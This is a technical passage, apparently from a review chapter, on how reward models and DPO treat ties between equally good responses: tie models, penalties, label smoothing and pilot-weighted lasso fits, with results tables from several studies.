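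Viswanathan and colleagues discuss earlier work suggesting that a reward model needs large differences in reward to give the language model a strong enough signal. They argue that differences between good and bad responses help, but differences between equally good ones do harm. In one of their experiments, the reward combined instruction following with an irrelevant style preference. Training directly on this reward produced a model that overdid the style and followed instructions less well. Sorting the rewards into a few discrete levels first largely prevented this. In a more realistic test on instruction following and mathematics, discrete rewards were never significantly worse than the original ones and were often much better.

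The Ties score has not predicted results in use very well. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on these benchmarks, but the Ties and Focus scores correlated less with that result than the other subsets' scores did. Malik and colleagues say both subsets test abilities that none of the seven benchmarks measures directly, so those abilities may still be valuable.

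The reply is convincing for the margin part of the score. When a reward model picks among several correct solutions to a mathematics problem, any choice is correct, so over-separation cannot lower the result. The correlation should therefore be low even if over-separation seriously reduced variety.

Their reinforcement learning runs have the same limitation. A reward model that scored 31.1 on Ties produced a language model that averaged 60.2 over nine tasks, while one with a higher Ties score of 51.7 produced a slightly lower average of 59.5. But a language model that always gave the same one of several correct answers would lose few points on tasks like these, though a user who asked it for ten different names for a cat would notice the repetition much sooner.

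## Training on recorded ties

If raters can report that two responses are equally good, developers can train on those ties instead of forcing a choice, and only the loss has to change. The loss for a win is still the negative log of the probability the model assigns to that win. The loss for a tie is either the negative log of the tie's probability under the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model or, with half-win coding, the sum of half the loss for each response winning.

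### What a tie does to the margin

The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the margin $d$ shows how hard a single label pushes. A positive slope raises the margin. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss a win has slope $\sigma(-d)$, which is positive at every margin, so a win always pushes the chosen response further ahead. A tie entered as two half-wins has slope

$$\tfrac12\sigma(-d) - \tfrac12\sigma(d) = -\tfrac12\tanh(d/2).$$

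This has the opposite sign to $d$, so a tie pulls the margin towards zero. Under Rao-Kupper the slopes are $\sigma(\alpha-d)$ for a win and $\sigma(\alpha-d)-\sigma(\alpha+d)$ for a tie. The table uses the constants Chen and colleagues chose, which make equal responses tie half the time.

| Margin | Win, ordinary | Tie, half-wins | Win, Rao-Kupper | Tie, Rao-Kupper | Win, Davidson | Tie, Davidson |
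|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.23 | 0.52 | −0.37 | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.45 | 0.13 | −0.85 | 0.18 | −0.32 |

With $\nu = 1$, the win probability in Davidson's model simplifies to $\sigma(d/2)^2$ and the tie probability to $2\,\sigma(d/2)\,\sigma(-d/2)$. Apart from a constant, the loss is therefore exactly twice the half-win loss at half the margin. In DPO, halving the margin is the same as halving $\beta$, so training with Davidson's loss at $\beta = 0.2$ has the same optimum as half-win coding at $\beta = 0.1$.

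None of these losses makes two rewards exactly equal. When the margin $d$ between them is near zero, a tie pulls it toward zero with a strength proportional to $d$ (about $-d/4$ for half-wins), as a ridge penalty does. Suppose the rest of the data pushes a tied pair apart with a constant slope of 0.1. With one tie entered as half-wins, the margin settles at about 0.41, whereas a lasso penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ would hold it at zero.

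In DPO, tied pairs also have no effect at the start of training. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so every implicit margin is zero and so is the slope of every tie's loss. Ties only start to matter once the wins have moved the policy, and they then counteract that movement. A tie's loss is lowest when the policy keeps the reference model's relative odds for the two responses, even if the reference model does not make them equally likely.

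### Ties built from small metric differences

Chen and colleagues tested both tie models in 2024 without any tie labels from people. For Chinese-English translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference. The best and worst translations of each sentence formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. They trained with DPO on the clear pairs alone, with DPO on all pairs, and with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson losses on all pairs. When DPO training included tied pairs, the translation with the higher score counted as the winner.

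They measured margins on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs that they had held out. These are the results at $\beta = 0.1$:

| Training | Mean margin, clear pairs | Standard deviation, tied pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 0.6 |
| DPO, ties added as wins | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Rao-Kupper | 2.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Davidson | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

DPO trained on clear pairs separated tied translations by more than it typically separated good ones from bad. Adding the ties as wins shrank all the margins to about a third of their size but did not improve the ratio of the typical clear margin to the spread on tied pairs. With either tie model, that ratio was above 2. The tie models' advantage was smaller at $\beta = 1$, where the ratio was 1.3 for DPO on clear pairs, 0.9 with ties added as wins, and 1.8 and 2.0 for the two tie models.

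Chen and colleagues also used the margins to classify each held-out pair as clear or tied, whichever was more probable. With their constants, a pair counts as tied if the margin in either direction is below 0.85 under the Rao-Kupper rule, or below 1.39 under the Davidson rule.

| Training | Rule | Clear pairs correct | Tied pairs correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | Rao-Kupper | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
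| DPO, ties added as wins | Rao-Kupper | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Rao-Kupper | Rao-Kupper | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | Davidson | 84.4% | 46.3% | 65.3% |
| DPO, ties added as wins | Davidson | 59.1% | 82.8% | 71.0% |
| Davidson | Davidson | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% |

The tie losses do better here too, but by less than the ratios suggest. A few extreme margins must account for much of the spread, because if the first model's tied margins were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 13.2, only about 5% of them would be below 0.85, yet 33% were. Chen and colleagues write that this model "overwhelmingly" gave tied pairs preference probabilities near 0 or 1, but its accuracy under the Davidson rule means that 46% of them got a probability between 20% and 80%.

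Raising the cut-off from 0.85 to 1.39 increased the first model's accuracy by five points without retraining, and a still higher cut-off might have increased it further because the model's margins are so large. Adding ties as wins may therefore have helped largely because it made the margins smaller, which happened to suit these cut-offs better.

The comparison has no run labelled half-win coding, but the Davidson run is equivalent to it. The improvement over entering ties as wins therefore does not require a separate tie outcome in the model, only that ties are no longer recorded as a win for one of the two responses.

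### The effect on task quality

For Chinese-English translation, the tie losses matched ordinary DPO on quality while moving the model much less from the reference model. The starting model had a BLEURT score of 61.6. DPO on clear pairs raised it to 67.1, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model of at least 29. Rao-Kupper reached the same score with a divergence of 11.7, and Davidson with 13.3. DPO scored at most 66.6 when ties were added to the training data as wins.

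(These figures leave out DPO on clear pairs at $\beta = 0.1$, which scored 67.7 by exploiting the metric. Its translations were three times as long as the references, and a second metric, COMET, rated them below those of the starting model.)

On French-English translation, with only about 800 tied pairs, the tie losses had no clear advantage. All the methods reached similar BLEURT scores, but their best BLEU scores differed: 38.9 for DPO on clear pairs, 37.8 for Davidson and 36.1 for Rao-Kupper. BLEU counts words and phrases shared with the reference. One Davidson run produced translations more than four times as long as the references, so training on ties does not reliably prevent a model from exploiting the metric.

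Chen and colleagues had no scores for picking out ties among summaries of Reddit posts, so they trained a model with DPO on all the data and treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as tied. As a check, they reversed the labels on these pairs and trained again. An automatic judge preferred the new model's summaries to human-written ones 60.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% before the reversal, so the original labels on these pairs were evidently of no use.

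At $\beta = 0.3$, the tie losses did better than ordinary DPO, with win rates of 68.0% and 68.8% against 63.7%. But the losses respond differently to $\beta$, so comparing the best run of each is fairer. DPO on clear pairs and Davidson both reached 71.5%, compared with 69.5% for DPO with ties as wins and 68.0% for Rao-Kupper. With 256 test summaries, the standard error is about 3 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

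In a 2025 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added tests with two other kinds of ties. In one, a pair of translations counts as tied if different metrics rank it differently. In the other, the model attempts a grade-school mathematics problem eight times, and if all eight answers are correct, two of them form a tied pair. They report better results than DPO on both tasks. The mathematics ties are more convincing because both solutions are correct, whereas disagreement between metrics about a pair of translations looks more like a conflict than a tie.

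### Ties labelled by language models

Liu and colleagues first simulated labels from an invented reward function using the Rao-Kupper model. They trained one network with the ties and another with each tie replaced by a coin flip. The network trained on ties had smaller errors in its margins, but the average difference was only 0.021 at $\theta = 2$, 0.024 at $\theta = 5$ and 0.035 at $\theta = 10$. Their theorem about forced choices allows errors of up to 0.22, 0.96 and 1.62 at those settings. Either most simulated margins were too small for the bias to matter, or other errors were large enough to hide it.

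They then used two language models to label the HH-RLHF pairs whose responses were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 70B labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 72B labelled 3,553. With so few ties, training on the full dataset would have shown little, so Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on small subsets with different shares of ties. They compared DPO with a version that uses the Rao-Kupper loss, and used the large model that had not labelled the ties to judge the results. The Rao-Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and won clearly when all the pairs were ties. Liu and colleagues conclude that tied samples improve the reward model.

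The result for ties alone cannot support this. If every pair is a tie, every slope is zero at the start of training, so the Rao-Kupper version should remain the model it started as. Its win shows that fine-tuning on labels for near-equal pairs made the DPO model worse than no fine-tuning. That is a good reason not to train on such labels as wins, but dropping the pairs would also have avoided the harm. In the mixed subsets, the Rao-Kupper loss also changes how the model learns from wins, so the effect of the ties is hard to isolate.

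### Ties as evidence about irrelevant features

A better argument for keeping ties is that they affect other pairs. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post by researchers about their own conference paper, describes a method that keeps the ordinary loss unchanged. Developers add pairs of equally good responses and label them at random, or add each pair twice with opposite labels, which amounts to half-win coding.

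Random labels on tied pairs help reduce biases such as a reward for length. Suppose a model gives the longer response in a tied pair a margin of 1. The loss is 0.31 if the label agrees and 1.31 if it disagrees. The average of 0.81 is higher than the 0.69 for a margin of zero, so over many such pairs, not rewarding length gives a lower loss. This need not weaken the reward for quality, because tied responses do not differ in quality. A large network can still memorise the random label on a single pair, and training on each pair with both labels avoids this.

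The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, preference training puts weight on irrelevant features that correlate with quality, even with unlimited data. They tested the remedy on a 1-billion-parameter language model that recommends hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, and irrelevant features such as the street number correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data.

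| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, similar irrelevant features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, very different irrelevant features | 92% | 83% | 87% |

More data is unlikely to explain the gain, since both sets of ties were the same size. In a separate test with a small neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25% as the number of clear pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70% at 32,000 pairs. These ties were only approximate, which matters because exact ties are hard to find. All of these tests were synthetic, though, and the irrelevant features of real responses are rarely so easy to vary.

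In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) examine which ties are worth training on. The model learns nothing from a tie to which it already gives a zero margin. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie with margin $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with a margin of 2 has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.2. Moya and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the ties that the current model separates most. Chen and colleagues chose their summarisation ties by the smallest margin, which by this reasoning selects the least useful ones.

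The rule is safe only if the tie labels are reliable. Moya and colleagues make their ties by changing irrelevant features of a response, so they know the two versions are about equally good. When raters supply the labels, a large margin may mean the model has been misled by length or style, or that the raters missed a real difference. Choosing the ties with the largest margins would then also include the raters' worst mistakes.

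### Graded preferences and ordinal rewards

Many datasets record how much better one response is, which could help a model give near-equal responses a small margin. Two simple losses use this grade $m$, which might be 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". The scaled Bradley-Terry loss, $-m\log\sigma(d)$, gives strong preferences more weight. The margin loss, $-\log\sigma(d-m)$, requires a larger margin for them. Wang and colleagues trained their HelpSteer3 reward models with the scaled loss because earlier work had found it better than both the margin loss and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

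Neither loss penalises a margin for being too large. At a margin of 1, a "slightly better" label still pushes the margin up, with a slope of 0.27 under the scaled loss and 0.50 under the margin loss. A grade of zero has no effect under the scaled loss. The Rao-Kupper loss for a win is a margin loss with $m = \alpha$, so a developer who adopts it but has no ties to train on will get larger margins.

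An ordered model with several cutpoints does better in this respect. Suppose "slightly better" means that the rater perceived a gap between 0 and 1. Its probability is

$$\sigma(1-d) - \sigma(-d),$$

which is highest at $d = 0.5$. A single label then gives a finite target, and the loss pulls larger margins back down. Only the most extreme grade still pushes without limit. The targets depend on the cutpoints, however, and raters may not agree on what "slightly" means.

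The HelpSteer3 experiments weakly suggest that training on data with many close calls, such as the multilingual part, helps. When Wang and colleagues padded the worse response to make it longer, the reward model trained on the English parts picked the better response 59.8% of the time instead of 84.6%. For the multilingual model, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. This fits the idea that training on close pairs makes a model ignore length, but the two datasets also differ in language, prompts and raters, and neither model trained on the pairs with a grade of zero. A language model trained against the English reward model also scored much higher on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, than one trained against the multilingual reward model (87.0 against 69.8).

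*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* trains on soft labels, which record how annotators' votes were split rather than just the winner. With these labels, an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would give a three-to-one vote a target margin of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ and a two-to-two vote a target of zero, the same as a unanimous tie. The paper's model gives each response a Gaussian distribution of rewards, so it can also represent a split vote by a large variance. The same votes can result from a small gap with little variance or a larger gap with more, so the paper adds rough quality scores for single responses as a second source of information.

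Replacing the continuous reward with a rating scale does not by itself produce ties. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to give each response a probability for every rating, and maximises the probability that the chosen response gets a strictly higher rating than the rejected one, so an equal rating counts as a failure. If a model were certain that both responses deserve a 7, the probability of a strict win would be zero and the loss infinite. The paper shows that its objective steadily pushes chosen responses towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom, and presents this as an advantage for reinforcement learning.

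Its second training method adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" and keeps each response's ratings within the matching part of the scale. Two good responses therefore cannot get ratings at opposite ends of the scale, but the method still pushes their ratings apart within the "good" range. On a nine-point scale with three equal parts, their ratings could differ by at most 2. The extra labels changed average benchmark accuracy by at most one percentage point, but those averages do not measure whether equally good responses get similar ratings.

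### Inconsistent labels and discarded pairs

Developers often discard near-equal pairs. Chen and colleagues cite two examples from 2024. Meta trained Llama 3 only on pairs in which one response was "significantly better or better", and the developers of Qwen2 paired the best of several responses with the worst. The translation results support discarding near-equal pairs rather than entering them as wins.

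It also avoids the problem that raters use tie labels very differently. Llama and Qwen, given the same question about the same pairs, disagreed by a factor of four on how many were tied, and both found far fewer ties than Chatbot Arena voters, who report ties in a third or more of comparisons. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, propose another extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. *TODO* reports a "considerable amount" of ties in common preference datasets and in chat arenas judged by people, but a tie may mean something different in each of them.

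How much this matters depends on the kind of inconsistency. Suppose a careless rater answers "tie" 30% of the time whatever the responses are, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model. With half-win coding, a true gap of 0.2 becomes 0.14, a gap of 1 becomes 0.67, and a gap of 3 becomes 1.49. The largest gap falls from 15 times the smallest to less than 11 times, so clear and near-equal pairs become harder to tell apart. Dropping the ties would restore the true gaps. Occasional mistakes affect Rao-Kupper most, because the loss for a false tie on a pair with a margin of 3 has a slope of 0.85, compared with 0.45 for half-wins.

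If raters differ only in how large a gap they need to state a preference, a developer can keep their ties and give each rater their own threshold $\alpha_k$. A tie from someone who rarely reports one then counts as stronger evidence of a small gap. As with the discrimination parameter for judges, this requires only a record of who made each judgement. Separate thresholds would not help with a mistake that all the raters share.

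Discarding ties, however, removes the examples that would teach a reward model to ignore length and style. In use, the reward model often has to score several samples from one language model, many of them about equally good. When Chen and colleagues' first model scored the held-out ties, which were also near-equal pairs, it gave many of them very large margins. A developer who distrusts the raters' ties could discard them and make new ones, for example by rewording a response without changing its content.

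## Applying the penalty to a reward model

Most preference datasets record no ties, so it would be useful if the adaptive lasso could identify near-equal responses without them. This penalty, which Masarotto and Varin proposed, has been used to rank teams and journals, but no published study appears to have used it to train neural reward models. Whether it can identify near-equal responses therefore has to be inferred from derivation and from studies of related methods.

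The case for expecting it to work has four premises:

- near-equal responses have small estimated margins;
- the penalty sets small margins to zero;
- large margins survive;
- the network carries the result over to responses outside its training data.

All four cause problems for reward models. In a league with a long season, the first three are reasonable and the fourth does not arise, because nobody asks for the score of a team that has never played.

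### One label per pair

Suppose that each pair has one label, and that the network is flexible enough to give every training pair whatever margin minimises its loss. With the same penalty for every pair, that loss is

$$-\log\sigma(d) + \lambda|d|,$$

where $d$ is the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one. For positive $d$ the slope is $\lambda - \sigma(-d)$, which vanishes when $\sigma(d) = 1-\lambda$. The margin is then $\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$ as long as $\lambda$ is below one half, and zero from there on.

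| $\lambda$ | Fitted probability that the chosen response wins | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 4.60 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 0.49 | 51% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 or more | 50% | 0 |

This solution does not depend on the responses, so any value of $\lambda$ that ties two nearly identical answers also ties a good answer to gibberish. As with pairs judged once in the ranking method, adaptive weights do not help if they come from a separate fit to each pair.

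### Label smoothing is almost the same penalty

Developers already use something very close to this. Label smoothing treats each label as if it had a small chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, which changes the loss to

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d) = -\log\sigma(d) + \varepsilon d.$$

The two sides are equal because $\log\sigma(-d) = \log\sigma(d) - d$. For positive margins this is exactly the lasso loss with $\lambda = \varepsilon$, so when $\varepsilon < 1/2$ the two losses have the same optimum. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove the matching result for gradients, which is that smoothing subtracts a constant $\varepsilon$ from each label's upward gradient on the margin.

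The two losses differ when the model's ranking contradicts the label, so that $d$ is negative. At $d = -1$, the label alone pushes the margin up with a slope of 0.73. A lasso penalty of 0.1 raises this to 0.83, because it also pulls the margin towards zero, while smoothing lowers it to 0.63. If the label is wrong, the lasso therefore pushes the model more strongly towards the error.

This case is common. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that the margin, averaged over its ten reward models, was negative for about a quarter of the HH-RLHF training pairs.

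Studies of label smoothing do not measure ties. *GRAM* (2025), which derives a form of smoothing as a regularised Bradley-Terry loss, reports that the smoothing raised a reward model's accuracy from 82.1% to 83.6% on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2. Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset of film reviews, then used reinforcement learning to make a language model write positive reviews. The mean score for positive sentiment was 0.78 with an ordinary reward model, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with their own loss, which pushes margins wider than the ordinary loss does. But they had first removed all pairs whose true scores differed by less than 0.1, so the experiment contained hardly any near-equal pairs.

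Identity preference optimisation (IPO), an alternative to DPO, minimises the squared distance between the implicit margin and one half. When each pair has only one label, this target is the same for every pair, however similar the responses.

A single label does not contain enough information for the penalty to tie only the near-equal pairs. The missing information could come from repeated labels, from features that many pairs share, or from weights based on some other source.

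### Several labels per pair

Repeated labels work well if there are enough of them. Suppose the developer charges the penalty once per judgement, as happens naturally when the training loss is an average over judgements. If a share $\hat p$ of the raters prefer the first response, the lasso ties the pair when $\hat p$ is within $\lambda$ of one half, and otherwise lowers the winner's share by $\lambda$. Smoothing moves every share towards one half by the same proportion. With both constants at 0.1:

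| Share preferring the first response | Margin, no penalty | Margin, lasso | Margin, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.39 | 1.52 |
| 100% | infinite | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Applying the penalty to each judgement also changes what $\lambda$ means. A penalty applied once to each pair's whole record acts like a significance test, so it separates a 52:48 pair once there are enough votes. When the penalty applies to each judgement, $\lambda$ acts as a tolerance, and $\lambda = 0.1$ ties any pair up to 60:40 however many people vote. This is much closer to what a developer would want. Adaptive weights improve it further, because $\lambda = 0.041$ then ties the same pairs but leaves the 90% pair with a margin of 2.01 instead of 1.39.

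With few raters, though, the observed share is too noisy for the tolerance to reliably separate equal pairs from unequal ones. If four people judge each pair, this penalty ties only the pairs on which they split two against two, which includes 37.5% of exactly equal pairs and 26% of pairs with a true 70:30 preference. It takes about 96 judgements per pair to tie equal pairs 95% of the time. With that many, the penalty would wrongly tie a 70:30 pair less than 2% of the time. But reward data typically compare each response only once, as Sun and colleagues point out.

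### Features that pairs share

A network's shared weights can partly make up for this, because they pool single labels from different prompts. In the earlier example, responses with bulleted lists happened to win 13–7 across 20 near-equal pairs. If we add 20 pairs in which only one response is correct, and the correct one wins 18–2, a linear reward model with one weight for lists and one for correctness treats these as two records of 20 judgements each. A penalty of 0.15 per judgement removes the reward for lists, but removing the reward for correctness would take 0.4. At 0.2, the margin for lists is zero and the margin for correctness is 0.85, down from 2.20 without a penalty. With adaptive penalty weights, the margin for correctness could stay at 1.80.

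The best argument for using the penalty on ordinary data is that it would suppress weak, accidental patterns, which are one cause of over-separation. It would not suppress a misleading pattern that has strong support in the data. For example, if many comparisons favour longer responses, the penalty would leave most of the learned reward for length in place.

Real features are also much harder to separate than lists and correctness. Two good answers to the same question differ slightly in hundreds of ways, and some of those differences help distinguish good answers from bad ones. Reducing the margin between the two good answers to zero can therefore shrink the margin between good and bad answers, which the developer wants to keep.

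### Weights from a pilot reward model

In the ranking method the weights come from a first fit. The obvious equivalent is to train an ordinary reward model, take its margin $\tilde d$ on each pair, and train a second model with the penalty $\lambda|d|/|\tilde d|$. For a pair with one label and a margin that can move freely, the result is a tie if $|\tilde d| \le 2\lambda$, and otherwise

$$\sigma(\hat d) = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{|\tilde d|}.$$

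At $\lambda = 0.5$, pilot margins of up to 1 become zero, a pilot margin of 2 becomes 1.10, and a pilot margin of 4 becomes 1.95. Pairs with identical records now get different treatment, so the second and third premises hold. The quality of the result still depends on the first premise, that near-equal pairs have small pilot margins.

An overconfident pilot violates that premise. Suppose the pilot has memorised a random label and gives two equally good answers a margin of 4, while it gives a pair with a real but modest difference a margin of 1.2. The final margins are 1.95 and 0.34, respectively. The penalty shrinks the real margin nearly to zero but leaves the false one large because its weight is small.

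Uniform overconfidence in the pilot does no harm, because if every margin is ten times too large, multiplying $\lambda$ by ten restores the same fit. It becomes a problem when near-equal pairs get margins as large as those of clear pairs. This happened with a DPO model that Chen and colleagues trained on clear pairs, where the spread of the model's margins on held-out tied translations exceeded its average margin on clear ones. As a pilot, that model would have protected many of the ties from the penalty.

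### Repairing the pilot

One remedy is to score each pair with a pilot that was not trained on it. The developer splits the data into five parts, trains five pilots on four parts each, and uses each pilot to score the part left out of its training. This prevents a memorised label from inflating its own pair's margin. Biases that run through the whole dataset, such as a preference for longer responses, remain in all five pilots.

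A drawback of held-out scoring is that a small margin can mean either that two responses are equally good or that the pilot cannot distinguish them. If one response contains a subtle error, the pilot may give both nearly equal scores. The pair then gets a large weight, and the penalty counteracts the one label that could have trained the network to recognize the difference. A model trained this way would tend to miss the same differences as its pilot.

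Averaging over several pilots reduces training noise. The closest existing work to pilot weights is by Wang and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders and found that the average margin tracked label quality well. They sorted the validation pairs by average margin into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4's labels matched the originals on 95.6% of pairs in the top group, 54.4% in the group with margins near zero, and 16.4% in the bottom group. New models trained only on pairs with average margins near zero did no better than guessing on the validation set.

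This supports the first premise, but not conclusively. We would expect agreement of 54.4% whether most of these pairs were nearly equal or just too hard for GPT-4 and the annotators to judge. Averaging also cannot remove an error that all ten models learned from the same labels. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged four runs of one reward model with random parts of the network switched off, which takes less compute, but this did not make equal answers score more alike.

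Inverse weights can also cause a practical problem when the average margin is very small. For the request about an outdoor running routine, the mean margin was 0.0027, which gives a penalty weight of 370. For a request for a singer's home address, where one response refused and the other offered to comply, the mean was 9.16, which would give a weight of 0.11. A huge weight is harmless when each pair is fitted separately, because it only sets that pair's margin to zero. But a network's parameters are shared across pairs, so one such pair can dominate an update that affects all the others. Capping the weights would prevent this, for example by treating every pilot margin below 0.1 as 0.1.

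The penalty also does not depend on the sign of the pilot margin. On a question about how to study for a test, the ten models scored the rejected response 5.86 higher on average, so the label is probably wrong. The inverse weight is small, so the penalty would do almost nothing to correct it. Wang and colleagues instead flipped the labels of such pairs, which improved accuracy. For other pairs, they either required a larger gap where the average margin was already large or smoothed the labels. They report more stable reinforcement learning, but no results on ties.

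*ROPO* (2024) also uses the model's own margins to give uncertain pairs smaller gradient weights. This limits how much the network learns from a doubtful label but does not move the two rewards closer together.

### Weights from other information

A developer who already knows something about the pairs can avoid the pilot's errors. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes a Bradley-Terry baseline with three quality levels, which weights the loss by 1 for two responses at the same level, 3 for adjacent levels and 10 for "good" against "bad". This weighting alone produces no ties, but adding a uniform penalty of 0.5 would produce them. If each pair had one label and its margin could move freely, the margin would be 0 at the same level, 1.61 at adjacent levels and 2.94 for good against bad. A tie would then mean "same level", so two good answers would tie even if one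 were noticeably better.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, 2025) collects information about the gaps between responses without ratings, by asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger. It uses the answers to set a target margin for each pair in DPO, but they could equally well set the weights of a penalty. If several raters have judged each pair, their agreement could also set the weights, though a pair on which people firmly disagree would then look like a near-equal one.

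Information that two responses are equal is most reliable when they are equal by construction, as with a response and its paraphrase. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase each response in HelpSteer2, and trained a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between the original's score and the paraphrase's. They then altered the prompts and responses in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as adding quotation marks or typing errors.

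| Test set | Original accuracy: standard | Original accuracy: penalised | Accuracy lost after changes: standard | Accuracy lost after changes: penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 15.3 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 16.6 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 20.7 | 15.8 |

Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples helped less, so the penalty itself accounts for some of the improvement. The benefit also extended to kinds of change that were not in the training data, which is the best available evidence for the fourth premise. Oddly, the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing hardly changed on Chat Hard (6.6 to 6.4 points), although the model had trained on paraphrases. The lower accuracy on the unaltered benchmark is also a real drawback.

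Wu and colleagues do not report how the model scores two good answers written independently, which differ more than a response and its paraphrase. They also used a squared penalty, which would not be expected to make differences in reward exactly zero. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) tests an absolute-value penalty on differences in reward, but between successive steps of one response rather than between rival responses.

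### New responses

In a ranking, each difference can be exactly zero because each item has its own score. A reward model computes all its scores from the same weights, so it can't adjust each response's score separately. In a linear reward model with 100 features, for example, at most 99 pairs with linearly independent feature differences can have a margin of exactly zero, unless all 100 weights are zero. A new pair will almost never have a margin of exactly zero by chance, and the same is true in a nonlinear network, apart from rounding.

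Gradient training has difficulty producing exact ties even on the training pairs. The penalty pulls a margin of 0.001 toward zero just as strongly as a margin of 1, so a typical step overshoots zero and the next one moves the margin back. The soft-thresholding step that produces exact zeros in the ranking algorithm needs a separate variable for each difference. A penalty could therefore at most make the margins of near-equal responses small, and a developer who wants ties would still have to choose a threshold below which a margin counts as a tie.

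That decision can be made with a cut-off $\tau$, which treats two responses as tied if their margin is below it. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the system could pick at random among the responses within $\tau$ of the highest reward, which would restore some of the variety lost when tiny margins decide the choice. The cut-off would also work with an ordinary reward model. However, such ties are not transitive. With rewards of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2 and a cut-off of 0.5, the first response ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first beats the third. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards themselves, so it would need equal scores to treat responses as tied.

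Viswanathan and colleagues produce such scores by clustering. They run the reward model four times on each response, with 2% of the network switched off at random, to estimate how uncertain each reward is. They then group the responses so that any two in a group probably have rewards within a chosen distance of each other, and replace each reward with its group's rank. The table shows the effect on the Ties subset of RewardBench 2. A pair counts as equal if its rewards differ by less than 10% of the spread for that prompt.

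| Reward model | Unequal pairs ordered correctly: before | Unequal pairs ordered correctly: after | Equal pairs scored as equal: before | Equal pairs scored as equal: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

The method requires no retraining of the reward model and slowed reinforcement learning by about 15%. For both Skywork models, it still failed to treat nearly half of the equal pairs as ties, and the large gain for GRM came with many more mistakes on unequal pairs. The settings vary by model, and Viswanathan and colleagues chose them using 13 handwritten prompts whose equally good answers they had labelled. For the Skywork models they chose a distance of 10, which would mean odds of about 22,000 to one if read as log-odds.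 The Bradley-Terry formula would not suggest that cut-off, so a developer needs at least a few labelled ties even for this method.

### Fusing first and training afterwards

The approach closest to the original method does the penalised fit separately, before training the network. For each prompt, the developer collects several responses and many judgements comparing them, estimates the responses' strengths with the adaptive ranking lasso, and trains the network on those scores. Four responses have only six pairwise differences to penalise, so the computation is trivial, though it becomes unwieldy for thousands of items.

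Suppose 100 people judge each of the six pairs among responses A, B, C and D. A beats B 52–48, C 75–25 and D 91–9. B beats C 73–27 and D 90–10, and C beats D 77–23. With a single $\lambda$ of 3.84 for the whole fit, the scores are:

| Response | Maximum likelihood | Adaptive lasso | Refitted with A and B fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| C | −0.22 | −0.17 | −0.22 |
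| D | −1.43 | −1.28 | −1.43 |

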